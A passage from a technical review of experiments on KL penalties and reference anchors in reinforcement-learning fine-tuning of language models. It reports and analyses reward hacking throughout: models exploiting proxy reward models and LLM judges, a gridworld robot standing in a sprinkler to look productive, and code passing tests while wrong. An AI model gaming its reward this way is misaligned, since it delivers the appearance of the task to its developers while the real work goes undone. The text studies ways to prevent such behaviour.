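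The reference may also be less trustworthy than its probabilities suggest. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that when the reference is a learned predictor of a trusted agent's behavior, a KL constraint toward it stops being reliable once the trained system is capable enough. A predictor that is unsure what the agent would do must give some probability to acts the agent would never choose, and the optimal policy multiplies that probability. Cohen and colleagues judged current systems too weak to show the failure in full, though they saw some sign of it in an experiment with a language model.

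Derivations can therefore show the conditions under which a constrained model may outperform an unconstrained one. For it to earn more true reward, the proxy must be wrong on answers the reference rarely gives, and the proxy's errors must not have heavy tails unless the penalty can handle them. For it to be more capable in the geometric model, the safety and capability directions must be more than 90° apart. When they are less than 90° apart, alignment training itself raises capability, and a tighter constraint reduces that gain. Establishing that a particular model meets these conditions requires measuring how often the reference exploits the reward, how well the proxy tracks the true reward on the reference's answers, and whether the safety and capability directions overlap positively or negatively.

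## Experiments with KL penalties when the reward is imperfect

An experiment that tests whether a KL penalty protects the true reward needs both the proxy score that training optimizes and a separate measure of what the designers wanted. Human ratings could provide that measure, but collecting enough of them is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

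### Overoptimization with a synthetic judge

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study as their "gold" judge. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The language model had already learned from example answers, so it was partly aligned.

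The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling the formula was d × (a − b × d). Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

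In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b). The second point is about 7.4 times as far from the starting model as the first, measured in KL divergence. Training past the second point produces a worse model than the starting one.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the optimization than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

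These runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty's strength, with the language model and the proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. At any given distance from the starting model, a penalized run had a higher proxy score than the unpenalized run but the same gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping the unpenalized run early would. A penalized model therefore has a higher gold score than an unpenalized one trained well past its peak, but only matches one stopped at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

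Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty were still constrained, because the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can move the model from a recent copy of itself. This slows the model's drift from its starting point. The indirect limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why. The protection is unlikely to come from the copy's alignment, since the copy is nearly the same as the model being trained.

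The gold score is also a weak measure of ability, because a model can raise it by presenting its answers better without learning to solve harder problems.

### Penalties on actions and on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues used five environments to test penalties based on their theorem about correlated proxies. Four are simulations in which a program can compute the true reward. The fifth is RLHF, where a large reward model again provides the true reward.

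| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: automated cars merge onto a highway | Imitates a standard model of human driving | Average speed | Short average commute |
| Pandemic: a policy sets lockdown levels | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies | Omits the political cost of some decisions | Includes that cost |
| Glucose: a policy doses insulin for a simulated patient | Imitates a standard feedback controller | Low spending on insulin | Low health risk |
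| RLHF | Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on example answers | A 70-million-parameter reward model | An 8-billion-parameter reward model |
| Gridworld: a robot waters tomatoes | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Tomatoes watered |

The researchers penalized the difference between the trained and reference policies in one of two ways. The first used action probabilities, as ordinary RLHF does. The second used how often each policy visits each state or each state-action pair. Visit frequencies are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers trained a separate discriminator network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimated the divergence from its output. The two kinds of penalty are the same for single replies, so the RLHF task needed only the first.

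Laidlaw and colleagues tried 7 to 14 strengths of each penalty, with five training runs per strength. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
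| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

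Every penalty beat unpenalized training by a wide margin. In traffic, RLHF and the gridworld, every penalty at its best strength also beat the reference. However, the state-only KL penalty was unreliable in traffic, where its standard deviation across runs was 22.6, so at least one run failed badly. In the pandemic task, only the penalties on visited states clearly improved on the reference. The KL penalty on actions beat it by 0.06, which is about the spread between runs, and Laidlaw and colleagues counted this as no improvement.

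In the glucose task, both penalties on actions left the policy slightly worse than its reference. A policy that gives a little less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual glucose levels prevents this.

Choosing the right strength was also difficult. In the RLHF task, only two of the nine KL strengths beat the reference, compared with five of the nine χ² strengths. The three weakest KL penalties left the true reward near its unpenalized level, and the two strongest ended slightly below the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

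As a further check on the RLHF models, GPT-4o-mini compared each one's answers with those of the reference model it started from. The χ² models won 52.8% of comparisons at the median and the KL models won 51.5%. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9%, so it had exploited the proxy despite the penalty. Even the successful models were only slightly better than the reference.

### How much of the gain is recovery

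Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings of the simulated tasks mainly to make sure that the unpenalized baseline would optimize the proxy thoroughly and exploit it. They did not include an early-stopped baseline, although early stopping did as well as a KL penalty in the study by Gao and colleagues. The gap between the penalized and unpenalized rows therefore shows how much damage the penalty can prevent. Only a comparison with the reference shows whether the model became better at the task.

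The next table splits the best penalized policy's lead over free training into those two parts.

| Environment | Lead over free training | Return to the reference's level | Gain beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | 56.23 | 98% | 2% |
| Pandemic | 19.33 | 90% | 10% |
| Glucose (thousands) | 551.4 | 95% | 5% |
| RLHF | 7.78 | 93% | 7% |
| Gridworld | 6.82 | 51% | 49% |

In four of the five environments, at least 90% of the lead comes from undoing the damage caused by the faulty reward. These percentages depend on how bad the exploit's outcome is, and in traffic it could be arbitrarily bad because the cars behind a blocked on-ramp wait forever. The remaining gains can still be substantial. The best traffic policy had half the reference's cost, and the best glucose policy had about a third less health risk than the reference.

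A policy trained on the true reward is a stricter comparison. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the best penalized policy closed about 85% of the gap between the reference and that policy. In the pandemic task it closed only 21%, presumably because the proxy contains no information about political cost. In all three tasks, a designer who could write down the true reward would do better to train on it.

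The gridworld is the exception, since the best penalized policy scored 9.17 and training on the true reward reached only 8.54. One likely reason is that the penalty kept the policy close to a reference that had already learned from the true reward, while the other run had to learn the task from scratch. Laidlaw and colleagues also added random actions to the reference to leave room for improvement, so part of the gain over the reference may come from removing those mistakes.

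### Training against the worst plausible reward

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their worst-case training method, max-min, in the same five environments. They also tested a linear version, which also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. They compared both with a re-run of ORPO, the method that penalizes visited states, and with a version of ORPO whose discriminator had more training.

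| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better-trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |

The max-min policy beat its reference in all five environments. This is stronger evidence than the earlier result because Liu and colleagues chose the assumed correlation using the policy's worst-case score, without consulting the true reward. The method's average true reward was close to ORPO's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

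In the pandemic task, the re-run of ORPO scored below the reference. The original discriminator had too little training to estimate visit frequencies well, and more training raised the result above the reference. Training the discriminator more also lowered the true reward in traffic and the gridworld. Measuring distance more accurately therefore made the policy safer against unknown rewards but did not always improve its true reward.

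Max-min training made the largest difference in the worst case. Liu and colleagues measured worst-case performance in standard deviations of the true reward, with the reference at zero. In traffic, ORPO's worst case was −19,600 and max-min's was −268. In RLHF, the figures were −1.84 and −0.10. All four are negative, so even the robust policy was not guaranteed to beat the reference under every plausible reward.

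The linear version did have such a guarantee for rewards made only from the proxy's own features, of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task. These values fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the reward could include features that training had left out, such as political cost, so the guarantee depended on knowing in advance what the proxy was missing.

### Replacing the fixed anchor with corrections

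A fixed reference eventually limits what a model can learn, even when it prevents exploits. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reference model to correct the trained model's answers. After the trained model answers a prompt, the reference model either repeats the answer or makes minimal corrections. The trained model then learns to imitate the corrected version, but only if that version earned more reward than the original. As the trained model improves, fewer corrections earn more reward than the original answers, so the constraint weakens.

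"When Holding a Model Close to an Aligned Reference Made It More Capable" first compared the refiner with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both the starting model and the reference. The models were trained on dialogue, scored by a learned reward model, and on programming, scored by compiling the code and running tests. In both tasks, the unconstrained model improved for a while before its reward collapsed to a low level. The model with the fixed penalty remained stable but stopped improving, while the model with the refiner kept gaining reward as it moved further from the reference.

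The dialogue result is evidence only about a proxy, because Ma and colleagues reported the same reward that training optimized and no separate measure of quality. A correction that exploited the reward model would have passed the filter, which used that reward too. The programming reward is a much more direct measure of ability, although code can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong.

To test ability directly, the researchers trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and measured it on four benchmarks. They compared the results with DAPO's, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose success led many developers to drop the KL penalty. Scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

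| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 25.2 |
| DAPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| DAPO with refiner | 20.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 33.0 |

The model with the refiner beat both its starting point and DAPO on every benchmark, so this gain is more than recovery from a collapse. Its advantage over DAPO is 3.7 points, or about 13%. Ma and colleagues report that advantage as 30.8%, which is the improvement over the starting model.

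It is less clear that the constraint produced the gain. The refiner receives the reward for each programming answer and gets a second attempt, so the model learns from successful repairs as well as from its own attempts. Training also took 48% longer, and DAPO did not get the extra time. The settings for the DAPO run include a KL coefficient of 0.01, so this baseline may also have been constrained. The starting score of 12.8% on HumanEval is very low for a coding model, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format that the test program requires.

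The comparison with a fixed KL penalty has a different weakness. Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with the default penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to restore stability. They used the resulting settings for the refiner too. This shows that the refiner can work at a learning rate that is difficult for a fixed penalty, but a lower rate might have suited the fixed penalty better.

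### The reference's alignment and its distance from the exploit

The glucose experiment partly separates these two influences. The reference was the same for every penalty, so its alignment did not change. The policy scored −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions, slightly worse than the reference, and −48.9 with a KL penalty on states and actions, far better than the reference. The result depended on whether the penalty measured distance in a way that detected the exploit.

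Some constraints work without an external reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalized the size of the training gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes when the model's weights change. They argued that exploits are often narrow peaks in the proxy reward, so a model that stays in flatter regions is less likely to find them.

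In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model was trained on school maths with rewards from a language-model judge that could see the correct answers. The model's true score kept improving with the gradient penalty, but without it the model learned to exploit the judge and its true score collapsed. The gradient penalty also gave better results than a KL penalty in RLHF, according to GPT's comparisons of the answers. Ackermann and colleagues note that their theory does not exclude exploits in flat regions, and that its proof covers continuous actions, not the discrete words of a language model. Still, the experiments show that a constraint can prevent reward exploitation without an aligned model to stay close to.

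As in the worked example, a reference's conduct matters because it affects how rarely the reference produces the exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the same condition for rewards from fallible answer-checkers. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image-generating models, notes that when the reference gives two outputs equal probability, the proxy alone determines which one is favored. Safety training would give no further protection against an exploit that the reference already avoids.

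None of these experiments replaced an aligned reference with an equally capable but less aligned one, so they cannot rule out a separate benefit from alignment, though their results can be explained without it. The glucose reference imitates a feedback controller that adjusts insulin by a formula. It has no training in honesty or harmlessness, and it protected the simulated patient because it did not cut doses to save money.

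## Experiments with KL penalties when answers can be checked

A program that checks a model's final answer against a known solution makes far fewer mistakes than a learned reward model. When the reward is correct, a KL penalty can only lower the probability of a right answer at the optimum. If a penalized model still does better on maths or programming problems, the cause must be something other than protection from a faulty reward.

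A KL penalty may help by keeping training stable and preventing the model's answers from narrowing too early. It may also reduce forgetting. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the penalty's weight, β, is zero, the training objective makes no reference to the starting model. A model that gets every training problem right then earns the maximum reward even if it has lost its other skills, whereas a small penalty favors the solution closest to the reference. Answer-checkers also make some errors, but the penalty doesn't account for which answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that it limits how much the model changes, not the direction of the change.

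How much the penalty lowers accuracy depends heavily on β. Under the formula for the optimum, a model that starts out solving a problem 10% of the time will solve it 23% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 0.3 and more than 99% at β = 0.1.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can evaluate. Training programs estimate it from the answers the model happens to give. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied how the choice of estimate affects training. For each token (a word or word fragment), let r be the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's. The two common estimators are:

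- K1 = −log r
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose again that the reference answers "yes" half the time and the trained model 90% of the time. K1 is 0.59 for a "yes" and −1.61 for a "no", while K3 is 0.14 for a "yes" and 2.39 for a "no". Both average 0.37, the true divergence, when weighted by how often the trained model gives each answer. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

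A training program can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. When the estimate is in the reward, training treats it as a fixed deduction and makes heavily penalized answers less common. When it is in the loss, training treats the sampled answers as given and changes the probabilities in the estimate's formula. The true gradient of the KL divergence includes both effects, because changing the model's weights changes each answer's penalty and how often the model produces that answer.

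For K1, the loss part averages zero, so placing K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient. No other single placement of either estimator is unbiased (correct on average). The table shows the penalty's average slope in the yes-or-no example, measured against the model's log-odds of answering "yes". The true slope is 0.20, and a positive slope pushes the model back toward the reference. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from real training.

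| Estimator and placement | Slope in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

With K3 in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the model away from the reference. The rare answer "no" gets a large deduction, so training makes it even rarer. K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss pulls the model back, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient resembles that of the forward KL, the divergence with the two models swapped. K3 in the loss is common because it is part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and scores each one against the group's average.

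### Scores with and without the penalty

Shah and colleagues trained two models, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH collection. Each model's reference was its own starting version, and β ranged from 0.05 to 1. They tested the trained models on two sets of maths problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

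With both stable versions of the penalty, a lower β gave higher scores. K1 in the reward also beat K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average improvement was 6.21% in maths and 19.06% in the sciences. For Llama, it was 15.94% in maths and 3.65% in the sciences. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 40 to 42.5 points would be about 6%.

The percentages compare two ways of applying a penalty, so they do not show that either is better than no penalty. Part of the difference may also come from the penalty's strength. In the yes-or-no example, K3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as K1 in the reward at the same β, and weaker penalties did better throughout. Shah and colleagues found that models trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, although they did not think this directly explained the scores. They also tried putting each estimator in both the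 reward and the loss, which makes either one unbiased, and these versions again beat K3 in the loss alone. Strength could still be part of the reason, because every unbiased version pulls less hard in the example than K3 in the loss.

To compare the penalties with no penalty, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 15,000 code problems, in which the model predicts a program's output from its input or its input from its output. The unpenalized run scored highest on new problems when the penalized runs used β = 0.1. A weaker penalty might have matched it, but there was no sign of a negative tax. The science tests included the starting model and both penalties but no unpenalized run, so they don't show whether the penalty protects skills outside the training material.

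### Training on out-of-date answers

Those runs updated the model using answers it had just written. Large training systems often save time through asynchronous training, in which some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from a copy several updates old.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with delay settings of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a setting of 10. Training without a penalty became unstable. Using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss prevented this on both tasks, and on Countdown a β of 0.005 was enough.

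Here the constraint helped even though the reward was accurate. The reference's alignment probably wasn't the cause, because the penalty stabilized training whether the reference was a raw pretrained model or an instruction-tuned one. The baseline was also handicapped by training on older answers. Developers can avoid this by using fresher answers, but training is then slower. A penalty that allows faster training is useful, but the time saved reduces the development tax. The penalty would reduce the performance tax only if the penalized model also beat a stable run without a penalty.

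### Dropping the penalty or resetting the reference

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system that drops it. The developers argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. They also checked final answers with rules to avoid the exploits that learned reward models allow.

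Starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, their model reached 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. They attributed the 20 points to five changes:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ignoring answers cut off for length | 6 |
| Allowing larger increases for unlikely tokens | 2 |
| Penalizing excessive length gradually | 3 |
| Weighting every token equally | 1 |
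| Skipping problems the model always or never solves | 8 |

None of these steps tests the effect of removing the KL penalty on its own. The result shows that a model can do well without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

DAPO also limits how much each update can change a token's probability, using a step called clipping that it shares with PPO. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The developers raised the upper limit to 28% because their early runs showed entropy collapse, in which a model's answers to the same problem become nearly identical. Such answers tend to earn the same reward, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards.

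In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA kept the penalty when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. They argued that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to raw pretrained models. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so staying near it was more valuable.

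They tested this by running GRPO with no penalty, with a penalty of β = 0.0001, with DAPO's looser clipping, and with an adaptive bonus for varied answers. Without any of these remedies, the variety of answers fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Each remedy reduced the problem somewhat, and the final system combined the penalty with DAPO's clipping. This comparison is evidence that the penalty helps keep answers varied, but it does not isolate how many points the penalty adds to the benchmark scores. Looser clipping had some of the same effect without a fixed reference.

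A KL coefficient β of 0.0001 has almost no effect on the optimum. To solve a problem every time instead of one time in ten, a model must diverge from its reference by at least log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty for that divergence is only 0.00023, while the average reward rises by 0.9. Any benefit must therefore come from how the penalty affects the course of training.

Even so, the NVIDIA team found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on. This may be partly because their estimator, K3, becomes very large when the model samples a token that the reference considers much more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same problem in its account of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). With a fixed reference, training stalls after a few hundred steps as the accumulated divergence suppresses the useful signal.

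The remedy in both accounts is to reset the reference by replacing it with a recent copy of the model. The NVIDIA team did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended their first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, but after a reset, scores continued to rise. The recovery cannot be attributed to the new reference alone, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and some later stages brought new data, new rewards or more answers per problem.

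By the end of training, the model had improved on its starting point by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These figures measure the effect of all the training, including learning to put puzzle answers in a particular kind of tag, which the starting model had not done.

A reset also weakens the tie to the original reference. If training reaches its optimum, the first round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). A second round from the new reference multiplies it by the same factor again, for a total of exp(2 × reward/β). Two rounds at β therefore have the same optimum as one round at β/2, and ten rounds the same as one at β/10. Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence in RLHF by keeping the original reference and lowering β on the matching schedule. This worked better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets. They attributed the difference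 to resets keeping the model near a good region it has already found, which lowering β does not do.

Whether to keep the penalty may depend on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open model, reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in maths. The model's developers also corrected the K3 estimator to remove the bias in its gradient.

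### Penalties and exploration

The penalty can preserve variety, but it may also stop a model from discovering solutions that its reference rarely produces. A model trained on problems with checkable answers usually beats its pretrained starting point when each gets one attempt per problem, but the gap often closes or reverses when both get hundreds. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) blamed this known weakness on the usual KL penalty, which they argued confines the model to answers within the reference's range. They replaced it with a forward KL penalty and a bonus for variety.

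Each model had 1,024 attempts at every AIME problem. With Qwen2.5-7B, the pretrained model solved 77.7% of the 2024 problems, the model trained with the usual penalty solved 74.4%, and the model trained with the full method solved 80.9%. On the 2025 problems, the figures were 64.6%, 65.7% and 71.4%. Results were mixed for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where the full method scored slightly below the usual penalty on the 2024 problems.

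The explanation is less convincing than the scores. Language models give almost every answer some probability, and a weak penalty barely limits how far training can raise the probability of a correct one. At β = 0.1, a correct answer that the reference gives one time in a thousand rises to a probability of 96%. The more practical obstacle is that training cannot reward an answer the model never samples, with or without a penalty. If the baseline used GRPO's standard K3 loss, it may also have been closer to forward KL than its label suggests. A run with no penalty would have been a more direct test.

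### Anchors that follow the model

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, made the reference change gradually by using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's own weights. Each update sets the reference to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the current model. With their recommended schedule of one update every ten training steps, the starting model still makes up about 60% of the reference after 500 steps.

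Zhang and Ba first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths. Its average score on six tests was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO with a fixed anchor, and 52.8% after the new method. They report the new method's gain over GRPO as a 34% improvement, which is the extra 2.5 points divided by the 7.3 points GRPO had gained.

They also trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. Some runs used top-k KL, a more precise estimator that calculates the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples the rest.

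| Training | Average on seven question sets |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 31.2% |
| GRPO, moving anchor | 34.8% |
| Moving anchor, top-k KL | 36.4% |
| Moving anchor, top-k KL, push toward less likely tokens | 42.5% |
| Moving anchor, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The moving anchor added 3.6 points. Shifting some probability to less likely tokens added 6.1, and switching to forward KL, which kept the model's choices more varied for most of training, added nearly as much. The largest gains therefore came from maintaining variety rather than from tying the model more closely to the original.

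Zhang and Ba found that they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of the model's weights. Their benchmarks compare different anchors and estimators, so the scores do not show how well an unpenalized run would have done before it collapsed.

Zhang and Ba also disagree with Shah and colleagues about where to put the penalty. A penalty in the reward penalises each token for all the drift that follows it. Zhang and Ba consider this unhelpful in long chains of reasoning, so they recommend putting the penalty in the loss. WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving anchor with a penalty in the reward, scored only 10.6% on the search task, though it also differs from their method in other ways. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement, since Shah and colleagues limited their maths answers to 1,024 tokens.

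### Safety after training on checkable answers

Supervised fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, even when the examples are harmless. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a KL penalty can avoid this.

In their theory, a model answers a prompt by following one of several possible paths. Each path has a probability of success, g, and a probability of being safe, s. At the optimum, training multiplies a path's probability by w = exp(g/β). The model's average safety then changes by

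change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

where both quantities are taken over the reference model's paths. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose a careful path, which is safe 90% of the time, or a careless one, which is safe 70% of the time. Its average safety is then 80%. If both paths succeed equally often, training doesn't change that average. If only the careful path succeeds, training at β = 1 raises average safety to 85%, and if only the careless path succeeds, average safety falls to 75%. When safety and competence are linked, training could therefore make a model safer or less safe. Cho and colleagues bound the size of the change, but their bound doesn't show its direction.

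When independence fails, they offer a second limit: the change in safety is at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. This limit is often too loose to be useful, because safety is a probability and can never change by more than 1. For example, √χ² is above 1 if each path always succeeds or always fails and training makes success nearly certain on a problem that the reference solved less than half the time.

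More seriously, the independence assumption leaves out the way training on one prompt can change answers to others. A maths reward does not apply to a request for help with a crime, so every answer to that request earns the same reward and the formula predicts no change. But in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, training on one problem also changed the network's answers to others. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can damage safety in the same way.

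Cho and colleagues gave each model 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts from five collections before and after training, and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. On average, reinforcement learning (RL) lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it by about 25. The results are less reassuring when combined for each model and weighted by the number of prompts.

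| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, maths | 26.0% → 28.6% | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | see below |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, maths | 14.5% → 16.9% | 77.2 → 76.2 |
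| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, maths | 9.8% → 13.8% | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 81.6 → 91.6 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. The other four RL models became slightly less safe. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers on the largest collection rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond the sampling error.

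Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the 32B model also learned much less from it. Its MATH500 score rose by 0.6 points, compared with 10 or more for the fine-tuned models. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, while the fine-tuned models solved more than half. A fairer comparison would use runs with similar gains in maths. The REINFORCE++ run, which had the largest gain in safety, finished at 57.8 on MATH500. Cho and colleagues list two different starting models for this run, and it scored below both.

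Only the GRPO run from Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly improved both safety and maths performance. It started from the least aligned model in the study, so it cannot show that an aligned reference caused the improvement.

Cho and colleagues used a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, and they report no run without the penalty. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning may therefore have nothing to do with the penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own recent answers, and it ruled out the penalty as the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning could gain much of the same protection by using answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data.

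### Stability and the alignment of the reference

When a KL penalty clearly helped with an accurate reward, it prevented unstable training or kept the model's answers varied. Both effects can make a model more capable, because a collapsed run stops learning, but neither requires an aligned reference. The NVIDIA resets and the moving anchor replaced the original reference with versions shaped by training on problems with checkable answers, and that training did not reward refusing dangerous requests or being honest about uncertainty. The moving anchor improved scores, and progress resumed after the resets. If the benefit had come from the original model's alignment, moving the anchor away from that model should have reduced it.

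Many of the reference models were barely aligned. The Qwen models without instruction training had no alignment stage, and the distilled model that both NVIDIA and Zhang and Ba used had learned mainly to imitate another model's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct best fits the description of an aligned reference, since its developers trained it to be both helpful and safe. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, keeping the trained model closer to this reference lowered the scores.

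## Experiments that average a trained model with its starting point

A KL penalty limits a model's drift while it trains. Weight averaging leaves the training alone and reverses part of the drift afterwards. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before training and θ for its weights after, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

where α runs from 0 (the starting model) to 1 (the trained model). Researchers can try many values of α without training again, and the averaged model costs no more to run than either original.

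### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging can easily ruin a network, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. For example, suppose a tiny network has two internal units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The network then adds the two units' outputs. If the first unit's weights are 1 and 1 and the second unit's are −1 and −1, the network's output always equals its input. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original network with the swapped version sets every weight to zero, so the output is always zero.

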